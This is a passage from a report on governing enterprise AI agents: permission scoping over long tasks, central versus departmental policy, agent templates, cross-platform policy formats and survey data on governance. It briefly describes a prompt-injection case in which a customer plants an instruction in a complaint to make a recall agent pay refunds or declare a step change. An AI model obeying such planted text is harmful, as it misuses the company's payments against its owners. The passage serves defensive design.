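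Vendor dependence is the hardest drawback to estimate because a company encounters most of it when it tries to leave. The retailer could move its Cedar rules to another platform, since the language is open source, but it might have to recreate its agents' identities, approval steps and registry entries. Before signing a contract, it could move one agent to a second platform and record how many hours the move takes.

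### Why longer tasks weaken task limits

A task scope protects the retailer because a small job needs few permissions. A long job may need most of what its department is allowed to use. If S₁ is the set of permissions for the first step, S₂ the set for the second, and so on, an agent that receives everything at the start holds the union of these sets:

U = S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

In an invented example, a retailer asks an agent to handle the recall of a faulty kettle. The customer service department's role ceiling contains eight permissions, and each step of the recall needs two.

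| Step | Permissions the step needs |
|---|---|
| Find the affected orders | Read orders; read the product catalogue |
| Warn the customers | Read orders; message customers |
| Pay the refunds | Read orders; pay refunds |
| Arrange the returns | Read orders; create return labels |
| Report to the manufacturer | Read complaints; email outside the company |

The union contains seven permissions, all those in the ceiling except viewing photographs, so the task scope is barely narrower than the ceiling. The agent can still pay refunds while it reads complaints in the last step, and a customer could exploit this by planting an instruction in a complaint. If the platform changes the permissions at each step, the agent never holds more than two at once and can't pay refunds while it reads complaints.

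The platform then has to detect when one step ends and the next begins. It shouldn't rely on the model's output for this, since a planted instruction could make the agent say it was time to pay refunds again. The retailer could instead use an outside event, such as the payment system confirming the last refund.

Taking away a permission doesn't remove what the agent has already read. By the last step, the agent can no longer open orders, but customers' names and addresses may still be in its context when it emails the manufacturer. A fresh session that receives only the number of faulty kettles would be safer, but it would lack details that might have improved the report, such as a customer's description of how the handle came loose.

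Jobs with more steps are also more likely to stall because the agent lacks a permission it needs. If each step has an independent 5% chance of lacking a permission, 23% of five-step jobs and 64% of twenty-step jobs will get stuck at least once, though these figures are calculated rather than measured. People who have to unblock these jobs will be tempted to grant the permissions for every step at the start. A good test would run the same long jobs with fixed permissions and with changing ones, and count the stalled jobs and successful attacks in each case.

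DoorDash's tool bundles show why a company might accept wider access. One bundle for developers combines selected tools for code, support tickets, monitoring, documentation and deployment, so an agent can investigate a fault and prepare a fix through one connection. Filters remove tools that the agent or user shouldn't have, and the gateway checks each call again, but the bundle still has to include tools for every part of the job. Kodwani and Vlasov plan to offer only the tools that seem useful for the current job, which would help if the gateway also refused calls to the others.

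Some long jobs already have a natural point at which to change permissions. Uber's Minions agent prepares a draft code change and stops before the shared testing system runs it. Uber added the stop to avoid wasting test capacity, but a company could also use it to remove the agent's access to the code and give a separate process permission to run the tests.

### Who should set the rules

A central authority is best placed to find dangerous combinations across the company. Amazon's registry sorts MCP servers by whether they give access to private data, expose an agent to untrusted content or allow outside communication. It then scans agents' configurations for dangerous combinations of these, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. At the retailer, customer service might approve an agent that reads complaints, and marketing might approve one that sends email. Each department could reasonably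 consider its own agent safe if it didn't know that the two exchange data.

However, requests to the central team can easily back up. If the owners of 1,500 agents each request one change a month, and a reviewer can handle ten requests on each of 21 working days, the company needs more than seven reviewers. The reviewers may also know little about the work they are judging.

A company makes better use of local knowledge when head office sets a minimum set of rules that nobody may loosen and each business unit adds the rules its work requires. Cedar suits this arrangement because a unit's permit can't override a central forbid. At the retailer, head office could forbid refunds of $500 or more without approval. The recruitment team could add a rule that a person must review every rejection, and the returns manager wouldn't need to understand employment law. AWS describes an open-source registry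 that gives the central team one view of everything while letting other teams run their own registries. Keeping the central minimum short is difficult. If head office adds a rule after every incident in any unit, it will end up with the full central system and its queue.

Separate controls from each supplier make most sense for a company with few agents and few suppliers. A supplier can observe steps inside its own product that don't pass through an outside gateway, and it can update the controls when it changes the product. If the retailer had three agents, all on Salesforce, a second platform would mostly add fees and another system to maintain. A central platform becomes more useful when staff would otherwise have to enter the same refund limit in four suppliers' consoles and could miss one.

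Checks that run inside each agent can use the full context of the task, which an outside proxy lacks. Uber considered a proxy between agents but put the token exchange in its development kit, partly because only the application could reliably pass on who had started the work. But every team has to install and update these checks, so Uber had to track down its older agents.

Uber combines several of these arrangements. Code inside the agents carries the identities, service owners choose the tools, and a central gateway enforces the limits. The retailer would probably do best to enforce a short set of minimum rules, set centrally, at its gateway and let each department add its own. It could leave low-risk agents, such as one that drafts product descriptions, to their vendors' controls.

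### Templates that come with the controls built in

Developers are more likely to accept central rules if following them takes less work than avoiding them. Kodwani and Vlasov found that teams would bypass the gateway unless they could register tools and agents without filing tickets. At DoorDash, registering a new server now takes minutes.

BCG, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, proposes "golden paths". A developer fills in a form, and an automated process creates a working agent or MCP server with an identity, a registry entry, monitoring and links to the policy checks. The developer then writes only the part specific to the job. For agents built some other way, BCG recommends blocking calls from anything unregistered.

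BCG estimates that templates shorten setup from weeks to a day and make teams about ten times as fast at shipping compliant agents. It doesn't explain how it measured either figure. Setup is also only part of a project, so shortening it doesn't necessarily make the whole project ten times as fast. If a refund agent takes three weeks of setup and nine weeks of design, testing and approval, cutting setup to one day reduces the total by about a quarter, from twelve weeks to just over nine.

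Agents built from a shared template also inherit its mistakes. If the template gives new agents permission to read all customer records, hundreds of agents may have it before anyone notices. The central team can correct the template once, but it still has to find and update the agents already built from it.

BCG also describes a large biopharma company that had hundreds of agents and had left governance to each platform. The company found duplicated effort, inconsistent standards and unclear costs, so a small team under the head of enterprise architecture planned a 12-month move to central control. The team began with the most important platforms, whose staff had resisted the change most, and involved those staff in designing the templates, which seems a sensible way to win their support. The case shows why a company might centralize, but BCG gives no results for incidents, delays or total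 cost, so we can't tell whether the move was worth it.

### Passing a policy between platforms

Suppose the retailer has agents on three suppliers' platforms and lowers its refund limit from $500 to $400. With a common format, the central platform could send the change once, and every other platform would enforce it. Forrester finds that this format is missing. It would need to carry three kinds of message.

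- A policy change would tell the systems that build and run agents about a new limit, a withdrawn tool or a new approval requirement.
- A warning would tell the central platform that an agent had started to behave unusually, so that it could slow or suspend the agent.
- A manifest would list a new agent's model, tools, permissions and limits before it went into service.

Until such a format exists, the retailer has to decide what to do if one supplier applies the new limit immediately and another takes a day. One agent might refund a customer's $450 claim automatically while another holds the same claim for a supervisor.

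The technical records have similar gaps. Forrester notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions don't yet connect an agent's costs to the business activity it supports or link its steps across suppliers' systems. A separate specification, FOCUS, puts bills from cloud, software and AI suppliers into a common format. The retailer could use it to compare what each supplier charges, but not to identify which charges came from fixing wrongly refused refunds.

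Forrester recommends adopting these unfinished standards now because adding the records later will cost more. That is reasonable for basic fields such as the ticket number, agent and tool, which a company will need under any standard. Building elaborate automatic links on a format that is still changing would be riskier.

In Forrester's February poll of 47 vendors, 92% had assigned a product manager or team to agent governance, while 40% reported customers explicitly asking to buy a control plane or something equivalent. Vendors may be preparing for demand they expect, or customers may want the features without using the name. The poll doesn't show whether the products work, and Forrester writes that integrating them is "nobody's job yet".

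### Whether governance speeds or slows deployment

Surveys have found complaints both that governance slows AI projects and that it lags behind AI adoption. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. A company with 50 projects would meet that threshold if one review ran a week late, so the figure doesn't measure how common delays are. A slow review may also have stopped a dangerous project. In an IBM survey covered in the same article, 77% of technology executives said AI adoption was moving faster than governance.

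Dissatisfaction with current controls is also common. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control and more than half said their AI could act on its own. These answers suggest that companies want better controls, but some respondents may want fewer approvals while others want more.

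Questions about future plans are even harder to use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of organizations with autonomous agents let them make some live changes based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier. Few companies rebuild their systems in a month, so much of the drop probably comes from changed plans or a different mix of respondents. The question also combines current practice with plans, so the figure doesn't show how many companies were already allowing such changes.

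Figures from systems in daily use come mostly from the companies that built them. DoorDash's quick registration suggests that a gateway needn't slow developers much, and Uber's token exchange is fast. According to Port, the strain at Uber has moved to testing capacity, the number of experiments the company can run, and decisions about what to build. Faster governance wouldn't get a feature to customers sooner if the feature then had to wait for a test. Uber and DoorDash are also large software companies whose engineers can build a gateway, so a retailer that buys one may have a different experience.

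A company with many agents could get better evidence by moving teams to a central platform in random order. For several months, it would compare the teams that had moved with those still waiting. It would count legitimate actions refused, serious mistakes, hours spent on upkeep and days from proposal to launch. Uber's gradual migration of older agents would have been a good opportunity to do this.
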